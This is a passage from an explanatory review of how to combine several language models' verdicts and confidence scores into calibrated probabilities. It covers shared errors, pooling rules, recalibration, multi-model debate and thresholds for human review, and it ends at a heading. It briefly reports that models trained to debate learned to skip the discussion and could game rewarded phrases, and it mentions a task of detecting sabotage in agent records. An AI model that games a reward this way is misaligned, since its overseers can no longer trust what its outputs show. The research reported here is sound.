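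A fifth or sixth model in the same system would probably have made most of the same mistakes, because it would have received the same passages and instructions. The error rate also depends on what the user meant to ask, as the eight cases involving the prompt show. Counting only conditions that a borrower must meet on regular dates lowers the share of unanimous negative answers that were wrong from about 5% to about 1%.

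A different model can sometimes avoid an error that the shared instructions encourage, though it can't find a passage missing from the text it receives. In 56 reports, all four models found a loan limit but mislabeled it, usually as a rule on how much capital a bank must hold, and the software discarded it. The prompt may have contributed, because its list of banking rules included requirements that lenders also impose. Gun later ran two more models with the same text and prompt, and one, from Alibaba, labeled the limit correctly in 41 of the 56 reports.

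Gun's estimates have a weakness because the two readers were also language models and could have missed the same limits. The readers agreed on 410 of the 420 reports. Gun also labeled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' verdicts. On the 30 clauses with a settled verdict, Gun agreed with the readers on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four. The readers had important advantages over the original four models because they saw whole reports and answered Gun's actual question.

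The shared errors also changed a research finding. When the software counted only the main text of each report, the share of companies disclosing a limit appeared to rise by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025. Counting the attached agreements too reduced the rise to less than 8 points. The four models agreed closely on the trend in both versions, so comparing their answers would not have shown that including the agreements mattered. A review process that sent only disagreements to a person would have accepted about 89% of the reports unread, including all the shared misses. Gun therefore recommends that people also read a random sample of the cases where all the models agree.

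## How should several judgements become one probability?

After several checks, a user has several verdicts or scores but needs one probability. The rules for combining them range from counting votes to fitting a statistical model, and each gives the right probability only under certain conditions. With an invented example, we can calculate the right probability exactly and compare each rule's result with it.

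Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If an answer starts with a 60% chance of being right, one acceptance raises this to 82% and one rejection lowers it to 18%. With more than one checker, the calculation is easiest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The starting odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An acceptance multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, giving 4.5, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7.

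If a second checker's errors are independent of the first's, its acceptance multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 13.5, or a 93% chance. If the second checker copies the first, the chance stays at 82%.

Suppose the two checkers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among right answers and also among wrong ones. By the formula used earlier for false agreement, both accept 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 85.5% of right answers and 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% of wrong ones. Two acceptances then multiply the odds by 85.5 / 19.5 = 4.4 instead of 9, which gives a probability of 87%. The second acceptance adds 5 percentage points instead of 11.

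### Counting, averaging and adding

The simplest rule is the vote share, the fraction of checkers that accept the answer. It doesn't account for how accurate the checkers are or how likely the answer was to be right before checking. It also gives acceptances and rejections equal weight, although in this example a rejection is much stronger evidence.

Averaging probabilities can account for the checkers' quality, because each verdict first becomes a score (82% or 18% here). The weights can be equal or unequal, as with the 0.8 and 0.2 in Multi-Perspective Consistency. But an average always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so two scores of 82% cannot produce 93%.

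Adding log-odds can. The log-odds of a probability are the natural logarithm of its odds, so multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds:

combined log-odds = log-odds(p₁) + log-odds(p₂) − log-odds(starting chance)

The last term is subtracted because both scores already include the starting chance, which should count only once. Two acceptances give log-odds of 1.50 + 1.50 − 0.41 = 2.60, or a probability of 93%. Without the subtraction, the result would be 95%. If the starting chance is 50%, its log-odds are zero and the last term disappears.

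| | Both accept | One accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of the two scores | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| Added log-odds | 93% | 39% | 3% |
| True chance, independent checkers | 93% | 39% | 3% |
| True chance, correlation 0.5 | 87% | 39% | 12% |
| True chance, second copies first | 82% | never happens | 18% |

Adding gives the correct probability when the checkers are independent, and averaging does when one checker is a copy of the other. When the correlated pair agree, the correct probability lies between the results of the two rules. A split verdict gives the same probability at a correlation of 0.5 as under independence, but it occurs half as often.

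One can also average log-odds instead of adding them. This differs from averaging probabilities mainly when a score is extreme. The average of 0.99 and 0.50 is 0.745, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.91. A score of exactly 1, which self-consistency produces whenever all samples agree, has infinite log-odds and would override every other score. The usual fix is to keep scores away from 0 and 1. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) limits them to between 0.001 and 0.999.

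### Too cautious or too bold

In the example, each checker's score is calibrated, since 82% of the answers it accepts and 18% of those it rejects are right. Averaging the scores of two independent checkers loses this calibration and raises the ECE from zero to 0.12. Answers with an average score of 82% are right 93% of the time, and those with an average score of 18% are right only 3% of the time.

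Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. This is because a calibrated forecast moves away from the starting chance only as far as its own evidence justifies. If two forecasts rest on different evidence and both point the same way, the combined forecast should move further than either, but an average can't. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) adds that an average becomes more underconfident as the forecasts become more diverse.

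The proof assumes calibrated forecasts, but language models' scores are often much too high. Averaging them can partly cancel the overconfidence, or leave a score that is still too high. The simple average has a good record in practice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1993 observation by Winkler and Poses that simple averaging seems to do at least as well as more elaborate methods.

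Adding log-odds has the opposite fault, because it counts shared evidence more than once. For the correlated pair, it gives 93% and 3% when the correct probabilities are 87% and 12%. The error grows quickly with the number of checkers. If nine checkers like these all accepted an answer, this method would put the chance of a mistake at about 1 in 30,000. In Kohli's panel of nine real judges, about 1 in 11 unanimous verdicts was wrong.

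A discount can correct for the overlap. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, add the log-odds of two models that give the same answer and multiply the sum by a number w:

combined log-odds = w × (log-odds(p₁) + log-odds(p₂))

With w = 1, this adds the log-odds, so two scores of 0.80 become 0.94. With w = 0.5, it averages them, so the result stays at 0.80. Elahi and colleagues chose w on questions with known answers, for pairs of open models that had read each other's reasoning. The best value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which turns two scores of 0.80 into 0.86. For their main method, the discount reduced average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with scores from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It left the ranking of the answers almost unchanged.

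When two models disagree, the formula picks the more confident model's answer and calculates its probability from the difference between their log-odds. If one model has a confidence of 0.8 and the other 0.6, the result before the discount is 0.73. This assumes that one of the two answers must be right. On a four-option question both could be wrong, and if the models' errors were independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, the correct probability would be about 0.65.

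### Learning the weights from known answers

With labelled answers, meaning answers already marked right or wrong, one can measure how informative each checker's verdict is. Two checkers produce only four combinations of verdicts, so a lookup table of how often the answer was right for each combination is enough. The table also accounts for correlation between the checkers. Ten checkers produce 1,024 combinations, most of them too rare for reliable estimates, so some simplifying assumption is necessary.

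One option is to weight each checker by log(a / (1 − a)), where a is its accuracy. This is the best weight if the checkers' errors are independent and each checker is equally accurate whichever verdict is correct. A checker that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the first outvotes two of the second kind, but not three. A checker that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its "yes" counts as a "no" and it is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. Li's version also allows for small samples by adding one to each checker's counts of right and wrong verdicts. A checker with seven right verdicts out of ten gets log(8/4) = 0.69, and one with no record gets zero.

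This suggests that weak checkers can be worth keeping. Li tested the idea on four benchmarks in which panels of 38 to 174 judges chose the better of two responses. After recalibration, the full panel had a lower log loss (the average of −log(the probability given to the correct outcome)) than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five.

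These losses are suspiciously small. A loss of 0.006 means that the method typically gave the correct response a probability of about 99.4%, on a benchmark meant to be hard. Perhaps nearly all the items had the same label, in which case recalibration could achieve a tiny loss with little help from the judges. The argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these figures. If the judges' reliability is known, adding one can't worsen the best possible score, because the best rule can always ignore it. But estimating many weights from few labelled answers can introduce enough error to cancel the benefit.

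Logistic regression drops the assumption of independence. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

log-odds(right) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The inputs x can be verdicts, confidence scores or anything else that might be informative, such as the length of the answer. The software fits all the weights together, so if two checkers nearly always agree, their combined weight will be about what one would get alone. This avoids counting the same evidence twice. The method works only if future questions resemble the labelled ones.

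### Estimating error rates without known answers

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each judge's error rates without any labelled answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes how it applies to language models acting as judges. The method estimates how common each correct label is and how often each judge gives each verdict when a given label is correct. It assumes that, once the correct label is known, one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

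The software can start with the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label. It measures each judge's error rates against these labels, uses the rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing the answers, but a simple case shows how agreement can reveal it. Suppose three independent checkers are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Checkers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. For each pair, double the agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Under independence, each of these numbers is the product (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are the two accuracies. For checker 1, therefore:

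(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

This makes a₁ 90%, assuming the checker is better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for checker 2 and 70% for checker 3.

The result can be badly wrong if the checkers share errors. Suppose checker 1 is right 90% of the time, while checkers 2 and 3 are right 70% of the time and always give the same answer as each other. Checker 1 agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same calculation now gives an accuracy of 100% for checkers 2 and 3 and 66% for checker 1. The best checker gets the lowest estimate because the calculation counts agreement between the two copies as evidence that they are accurate.

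Real panels have a milder version of this problem. Combining the verdicts of Kohli's nine judges with Dawid and Skene's method gave the right answer on 70.7% of the MNLI pairs, slightly below the 72.0% from a plain majority vote. The method also needs a lot of data. *AGORA* (2026) proposes an alternative for graded ratings and finds that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to match its accuracy, even when both methods' assumptions hold.

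### Correcting the final score

Whichever rule produces the combined score, one can refit the score to held-out answers, which are labelled answers not used to choose the rule or its weights. There are three common ways to do this.

Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A slope a below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling the scores towards the middle, while a slope above 1 corrects excessive caution by spreading them out. For the average of the two independent checkers, a = 2 and b = −0.41 turn 82%, 50% and 18% into the correct probabilities of 93%, 39% and 3%. Temperature scaling is the same method without b, and the discount w used by Elahi and colleagues is equivalent to it.

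A straight-line adjustment to the summed log-odds can't fix every error. For the correlated pair, adding log-odds gives 93%, 39% and 3%, but the correct probabilities are 87%, 39% and 12%. A line that corrects the first and last figures moves the middle one, which was already correct, from 39% to 49%.

Isotonic regression can correct all three. It requires only that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. The software sorts the held-out answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. For example, if answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time and an equal number scored 0.8 are right 60% of the time, both groups get a new score of 0.65. Because the method is so flexible, it may fit chance variation when there is little data. Merging groups also creates ties in the ranking.

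Beta calibration has three adjustable numbers:

new log-odds = a × log(p) + b × log(1 − p) + c

If b = −a, the formula is Platt scaling. Otherwise, it can adjust high and low scores differently. With a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a score of 95% falls to 81%, but a score of 5% stays at 5%. These settings suit a model whose high scores are too high but whose low scores are usually accurate.

In August 2026, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues) tested such corrections on five open models and three sets of math word problems. One of the scores it corrected was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the hardest set, this score had an ECE of 0.62, because the model was right only 35% of the time but its token probabilities were nearly always high. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.06 and temperature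 scaling to 0.09.

Fifty labelled answers were enough for a substantial improvement, and the harder set needed fewer than the easier ones. This makes sense because mistakes reveal overconfidence. A random sample of 50 answers from Llama would contain more than 30 mistakes on GSMHard, the harder set, but only about nine on GSM8K, an easier one.

### Corrections that fail elsewhere

Ma and colleagues then fitted a correction to one model and question set and applied it unchanged to another. The table shows the resulting change in ECE, where negative numbers are improvements. "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B.

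| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
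| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |

Eleven of the 16 results are improvements, but several of these are tiny, and the five failures are large. A correction fitted on easy questions lowers scores a little, which helps on hard questions but still leaves their scores too high. A correction fitted on hard questions lowers scores a lot, which can make them far too low on easy questions.

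The worst failure came from applying Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K. The ECE rose to about 0.82, which is also Llama's accuracy on that set, so the correction must have pushed nearly every confidence score close to zero. Temperature scaling here divides the model's raw token scores by a fitted number before converting them to probabilities. That number was 3.90 for Qwen and only 1.82 for Llama, so Qwen's value flattened Llama's probabilities far too much.

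These tests used scores from one model at a time. A combined score can go wrong in more ways because its correction also depends on how much the checkers' errors overlap. This overlap can change with the subject or when a developer updates one of the models. A user who changes a checker or moves to a different kind of question should therefore test the correction on new labelled answers.

### Do newer methods beat a simple average?

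*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes MUSE, which calculates its score by averaging only some of the available estimates. Four open models each answer a yes-or-no question ten times, and random resampling of the replies gives several estimates of each model's probability of "yes". To choose which estimates to average, MUSE starts with the one furthest from 50% and adds others in order of confidence. Once it has a minimum number, it stops when the next one would raise disagreement among those chosen by more than a set amount.

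Kruse and colleagues compared this with a plain average of all the models on three predictions from hospital records. These are the results for the main version of *MUSE*:

| Prediction | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, *MUSE* | ECE, plain average | ECE, *MUSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least 3 days | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | 0.584 | 0.605 | 0.033 | 0.350 |
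| Death in hospital | 0.595 | 0.596 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

*MUSE* ranked the patients better on the first task, slightly better on the second and no better on the third, and its calibration was worse on all three. But the calibration figures may be unreliable, because on the first task the plain average has an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.41. Giving every patient a 50% chance would score 0.25, and a method with so little calibration error could hardly score much worse.

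In another comparison, on predicting heart attacks, *MUSE* scored higher than the "naive" average for five of six groups of models. That average is the mean of the models' separate AUROCs, not the AUROC of their averaged predictions. For example, Qwen2 scored 0.535 and Mistral 0.601, so the naive figure for the pair is 0.568. The comparison therefore shows that *MUSE* usually beat a typical member of the group, which averaging their predictions might also have done. When all four models were poor, as in predicting high blood lipids, *MUSE* had an AUROC of 0.33, worse than guessing and worse than any of the models alone.

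Collaborative Entropy, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *COE* in March, measures disagreement about open-ended answers. Software groups the models' sampled answers by meaning, so each model has a probability for each meaning. The measure adds two parts:

uncertainty = average entropy within the models + average divergence from the pooled distribution

The pooled distribution is the average of the models' probabilities, and the divergence measures how far each model is from it. If one model always answers Paris and another always answers Lyon, the average entropy of the individual models is zero and their average divergence is one bit. If both models answer Paris half the time and Lyon half the time, the average entropy is one bit and the average divergence is zero.

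The total is one bit in both cases because Collaborative Entropy, with equal weights, is just the entropy of the averaged probabilities. *CUSP* (2026) sets out a standard identity by which the average divergence equals the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy within the models. Collaborative Entropy adds that average entropy back, so the two terms cancel, as self-similarity did in Hamidieh and colleagues' measure. Collaborative Entropy can't beat a simple average of the models' answers, because it is computed only from that average.

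Sun and colleagues compared it instead with the average of the models' separate entropies, which misses disagreement between confident models. On 200 TriviaQA questions, AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.683 with two models and from 0.687 to 0.772 with three. The first gain is well within the error margin of about ±0.07. The second is more convincing, but it didn't help with abstaining, as the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions rejected fell slightly, from 0.123 to 0.121. The answers assessed in the three-model test were also right only 37.5% of the time, which matches the accuracy of the weakest model. The best model's accuracy was 67.5%.

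Elahi and colleagues tested their combined score on 30 pairings of models and tasks, including exam questions, hate-speech detection and yes-or-no reading questions. Their main measure was accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. The main method raised this average by 1.4 to 11.0 percentage points over the better model alone, depending on the task and the type of confidence score. On exam questions, a weighted vote gained more than the main method (15.2 points against 9.4 with token probabilities). The main results don't compare the method with a plain average of the two models' probabilities.

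The clearest improvement over a simple rule comes from *DiscoUQ* (Jiang, March 2026), which examines the reasons for a split vote. In its tests, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered each question under five prompts that gave it roles such as devil's advocate and systematic verifier. If the answers differed, the model read all five and rated how far the two sides used the same evidence, whether the minority raised new information, how strong the minority's argument was, how certain the majority sounded, how complex the reasoning was and at what stage it diverged. A logistic regression then combined these ratings with the vote share.

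Over four question sets, *DiscoUQ* had an average AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for the vote share, which is a simple average of yes-or-no votes. On MMLU, a system using *DiscoUQ* could answer 66% of the questions at 95% accuracy, compared with 40% using the vote share. The vote share had the higher AUROC on ARC-Challenge (0.796 against 0.766), but the model was right on 96% of those questions, which left few errors to detect. *DiscoUQ* also had a lower average ECE (0.036 against 0.084), but it learned from labelled answers while the vote share was uncorrected, so recalibrating the vote share might have closed much of that gap.

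*DiscoUQ*'s ranking ability also carried over to new question sets. When Jiang trained the regression on three sets and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was still 0.802. This doesn't conflict with the failures Ma and colleagues reported, which were in calibration, not ranking.

Jiang also replaced two of the five Qwen prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC of the plain vote share from 0.798 to 0.881, higher than the 0.867 that *DiscoUQ* reached with Qwen alone. *DiscoUQ* reached 0.904 with the mixed team. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the mixed team raised the vote share's AUROC only from 0.647 to 0.675, and *DiscoUQ* did slightly worse with it than with Qwen alone.

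## Should the models see one another's reasoning first?

Most of the methods so far collect each model's judgement separately and then combine them. Models can also exchange arguments before they score the answer. This helps if one of them knows a fact or notices a mistake that the others missed. But the exchange may make their answers more alike, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

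### Three early procedures

*LM vs LM* (2023) tests claims by cross-examination. An examiner model generates follow-up questions for the model that made a claim, then checks the answers for contradictions. For example, if the claim is that an architect designed a bridge in 1890, and a later answer gives the architect's birth year as 1885, at least one of the dates is probably wrong. The method substantially improved the detection of factual errors, but it can't catch a false claim that is consistent with the model's other answers.

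*ReConcile* (2023) has different models discuss a question over several rounds and then vote, with more weight given to the more confident models. Models tend to state high confidence whatever the question, so the method rescales their stated confidence before using it as a weight. On one question set, this vote did better than a plain majority or the most confident model's answer. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from confidence weighting on olympiad math. A weighted vote without the rescaling was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a plain majority. The voters were three copies of one model, and they rarely disagreed about which answer was right.

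*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a discussion designed specifically to produce a confidence score. Models with different prompts or tools, such as web search, first answer separately and give their confidence. A new group of models then argues for these answers, with more models assigned to the more popular ones. They rate one another's arguments, and a model with web search checks doubtful premises. Each model reads one argument for its answer and one against, votes again and gives a new confidence with reasons. The final score is the average of these new confidence values.

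With GPT-3.5, this method had the lowest ECE on four of six question sets. On a set of ambiguous questions, its ECE was 0.026, compared with 0.052 for a baseline that combined stated confidence with agreement among six samples. But its Brier score was worse than the baseline's on four of the six sets, including this one (0.126 against 0.098). Its confidence scores may therefore have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although a difference in accuracy could also explain the worse Brier scores. The method also used search and several kinds of models, so it is impossible to tell how much the discussion itself contributed.

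### What another model can supply

Suppose three models check a contract and only one finds a clause that changes the answer. The other two would outvote it, but if the models discuss the contract first, it can quote the clause and the others can revise their answers.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies groups in which each model receives some search results that all the models can see and some documents that only it can see. Most models can't find the right answer alone. In every round, each model records a private answer, publishes an answer to the group and can share one of its documents. Discussion helped less when models published the majority's answer instead of their own.

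*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for letting models discuss their answers. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked in groups of three. They answered privately, then exchanged short messages until they agreed, for up to ten rounds. They estimated the number of disks in a jar, judged papers submitted to an AI conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the agreed answer had a lower error than the average of their opening answers. For the jars, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Showing the models one another's estimates without a discussion helped less.

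Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on the two tasks where the researchers tested them. The best single model also did better than the mixed group on three of the four tasks. The best model was Google's for the jars and the football but Anthropic's for the papers, so discussion is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust.

The agreed forecasts may have done better partly because they were more extreme, since a plain average of probabilities tends to be too cautious, as Ranjan and Gneiting showed. Recalibrating the average could have the same effect with much less work. This explanation can't account for the jar result, which didn't involve probabilities. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, also found that a model's confidence in the right answer can rise above every model's starting level, which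 no average of the opening scores could do.

### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that discussion alone doesn't raise expected accuracy. In its mathematical description, each model gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, each model adds 1 to an answer's weight for every model that gave that answer, including itself.

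Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right, so a copy's expected belief in the right answer after one round is:

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.60

If all five copies are right, the belief rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. These changes cancel out on average, however many rounds there are, which makes the process a martingale.

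The argument assumes that an answer's influence depends only on how many models gave it, so sound reasoning is no more persuasive than flawed reasoning. This leaves out the main reason for having a discussion, which is that sound reasoning might persuade models that were wrong. But in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies hardly changed from round to round, so sound reasoning had little overall advantage there.

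To find out how much a better discussion could achieve, the researchers ran a version in which a copy never abandoned a right answer. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83% accuracy over seven question sets, compared with 71% in an ordinary discussion. This version requires knowing the right answers. In a practical alternative, each copy had a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. After two rounds, accuracy was 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a plain vote on the opening answers.

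Models can also be trained to discuss better, but *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that its models began to skip the discussion and output only an answer. To counter this, the paper rewarded words and phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which a model could also learn to add without considering the other arguments.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues compared several forms of discussion with a vote among five copies. The table gives average accuracy over the seven question sets.

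| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote needed five replies per question, while the best discussions needed 15. However, the vote's lead with Qwen came entirely from simple arithmetic problems. On the other six sets, discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead without the arithmetic.

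*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared discussion with voting, using the same number of replies for each. Across 23 models, three rounds of discussion among three participants had no advantage over a vote on nine separate samples. Almost all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange, which raised the accuracy of ten teams of different models from 84.6% to 87.2%. Discussion can still repair errors, since these mixed teams corrected 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

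*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also held computation equal and found that discussion did only slightly better than voting, because its successes and failures mostly cancelled out. At least one method is an exception. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds confidence estimates and a memory of past experience to the discussion, and it beat a nine-sample vote on all three models tested. The memory may explain the result, since the nine samples had no access to it. But when most copies of Qwen3-8B started with the same misconception about economics, this method and two other forms of discussion all ended below 10% accuracy.

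### When agreement stops being evidence

Even if discussion leaves accuracy unchanged, it can make agreement useless as a confidence score. Suppose five models independently answer yes-or-no questions, each with 60% accuracy. They all agree on about 9% of the questions and are right on 88% of those. If discussion always brought them to the same answer while their average accuracy stayed at 60%, their unanimous answers would be right only 60% of the time.

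In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found a milder version of this pattern with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on hard exam questions. After discussion, 90% of the copies on average gave the most common answer, and the group was right 60.7% of the time. When the copies revised their answers alone, only 82% gave the most common answer, but the group was right 66.7% of the time.

The paper also reports that copies adopted the previous majority's answer 85.5% of the time. This figure seems to include copies that already had that answer, because only 13% of right answers became wrong and 19% of wrong answers became right. It therefore doesn't show that most copies changed their answers to match the majority.

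Larger models are less likely to adopt a wrong answer from their peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often models conformed to a wrong answer from a group of seven peers. When all seven gave the wrong answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, and those with at least 27 billion conformed 7.1% of the time. One dissenting peer was enough to make the large models conform less, while the rate for small models fell mostly when the dissenters approached a majority.

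After a discussion, models can give nearly identical answers even when they answer privately. When Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked their models to rate the sabotage records again, 417 of the 447 private ratings exactly matched the group's agreed score. Treating three such ratings as separate votes would count the same judgement three times.

### Confidence before and after discussion

Few studies measure how discussion affects confidence scores. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) did so with three copies of GPT-5.5, which played a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.535 before they read one another's arguments to 0.606 afterwards, which is still poor. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6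 and 0.7. The second-round arguments mostly repeated points from the first, probably because all three copies had the same evidence.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, stated confidence was less informative after discussion than after revising alone. On the hard exam questions, Qwen's average confidence was 4.2 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when the copies worked alone, but only 1.4 points higher after discussion. This gap also shrank in the other five combinations of model and question set.

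Calibration results are mixed too. *Refine and Align* (2025) reports that discussion about images lowered a measure similar to ECE from 0.207 to 0.133. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found no consistent difference in calibration between forecasts made with and without discussion.

Elahi and colleagues ran the broadest test, in which pairs of open models read each other's reasoning once and then revised their answers. The table shows how discussion changed accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, in percentage points, compared with the better model alone. The last column gives the change in F1, their measure of answer quality.

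| Task | With token probabilities | With stated confidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions | −1.6 | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Stance detection (VAST) | −0.9 | −2.2 | −6.0 |
| Stance detection (EZStance) | −5.3 | −5.1 | −8.2 |
| Hate-speech detection | +0.9 | −8.4 | −3.3 |
| College exam questions | +7.6 | +8.4 | +4.4 |

Discussion clearly helped only on the exam questions, which have definite right answers. The stance and hate-speech labels depend more on interpretation. The coverage measure also depends on how many answers are right, so some of the changes in it reflect accuracy rather than the quality of the confidence scores.

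### Recording the scores before the exchange

A practical compromise is to have each model record its answer and confidence independently before the discussion starts. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) begins this way, by asking each model for a probability for every option. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) lets the models see one another's reasoning but keeps their confidence scores private in every round.

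A recorded score applies only to the answer the model gave at the time. In the olympiad test, Jiang and colleagues asked each model for a private answer and confidence, then let the most confident one speak. In 20% of cases, that model publicly gave a different answer from the one it had just scored. Private scores can also be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.72 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on math but only 0.44 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is worse than guessing. Letting the most confident copy of Gemma answer was less accurate than choosing a copy at random.

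Elahi and colleagues have tested the compromise most directly. In their main method, a model keeps its opening answer and score unless the discussion raises its confidence by more than a fitted amount. The method then combines the two models' scores by adding log-odds. They also tested a version that combines the opening scores without any discussion. Across 30 settings, the full method's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was higher than this version's by a median of only 0.08 percentage points with token probabilities and 0.45 points with stated confidence. The 0.08 could easily be due to chance. They describe the version without discussion as substantially less effective, but these figures don't support that.

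Leaving out the combination step made a much bigger difference. When the system reported only the more confident model's score after the discussion, the median loss was 4.1 points with token probabilities and 2.1 with stated confidence. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the two models' scores, which can be done without a discussion.

Discussion did help on the exam questions, and the benefit there could be larger than the medians suggest. The test also involved only two models at a time, each with at most 32 billion parameters, and neither had documents that the other lacked. Discussion might help more when models have different information. Recording the opening scores allows a check of this on questions with known answers, by comparing them with the scores after the exchange.

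## When is a second opinion worth its cost?

A confidence score helps someone decide whether to accept an answer, withhold it, ask another model or refer it to a person. The best choice depends on the score, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and money a check would take.

Suppose a wrong answer that nobody catches costs 100, while a person's review costs 5 and always catches the error. If an answer's confidence score is p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × 100 on average. This equals the cost of a review when 1 − p = 0.05, so any answer with confidence below 95% should go to the reviewer. In general:

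Referral threshold = 1 − (cost of review / cost of an uncaught error)

If an uncaught error costs only 20, the threshold drops to 75%. It also drops if the reviewer misses some errors. With the original costs of 5 for a review and 100 for an uncaught error, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors lowers the threshold from 95% to 1 − 5 / (0.8 × 100) = 93.75%. If there is no reviewer and leaving a question unanswered costs 20, it is better to withhold any answer with confidence below 80%.

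The rule works only if the score is calibrated. If answers scored at 97% are right only 90% of the time, accepting one costs 10 on average, twice as much as reviewing it. A threshold of 95% is also hard to reach. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on MNLI, they were right about 91% of the time. At these costs, a person would have to review even those verdicts, so the panel would save no reviews.

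### When another opinion can change the decision

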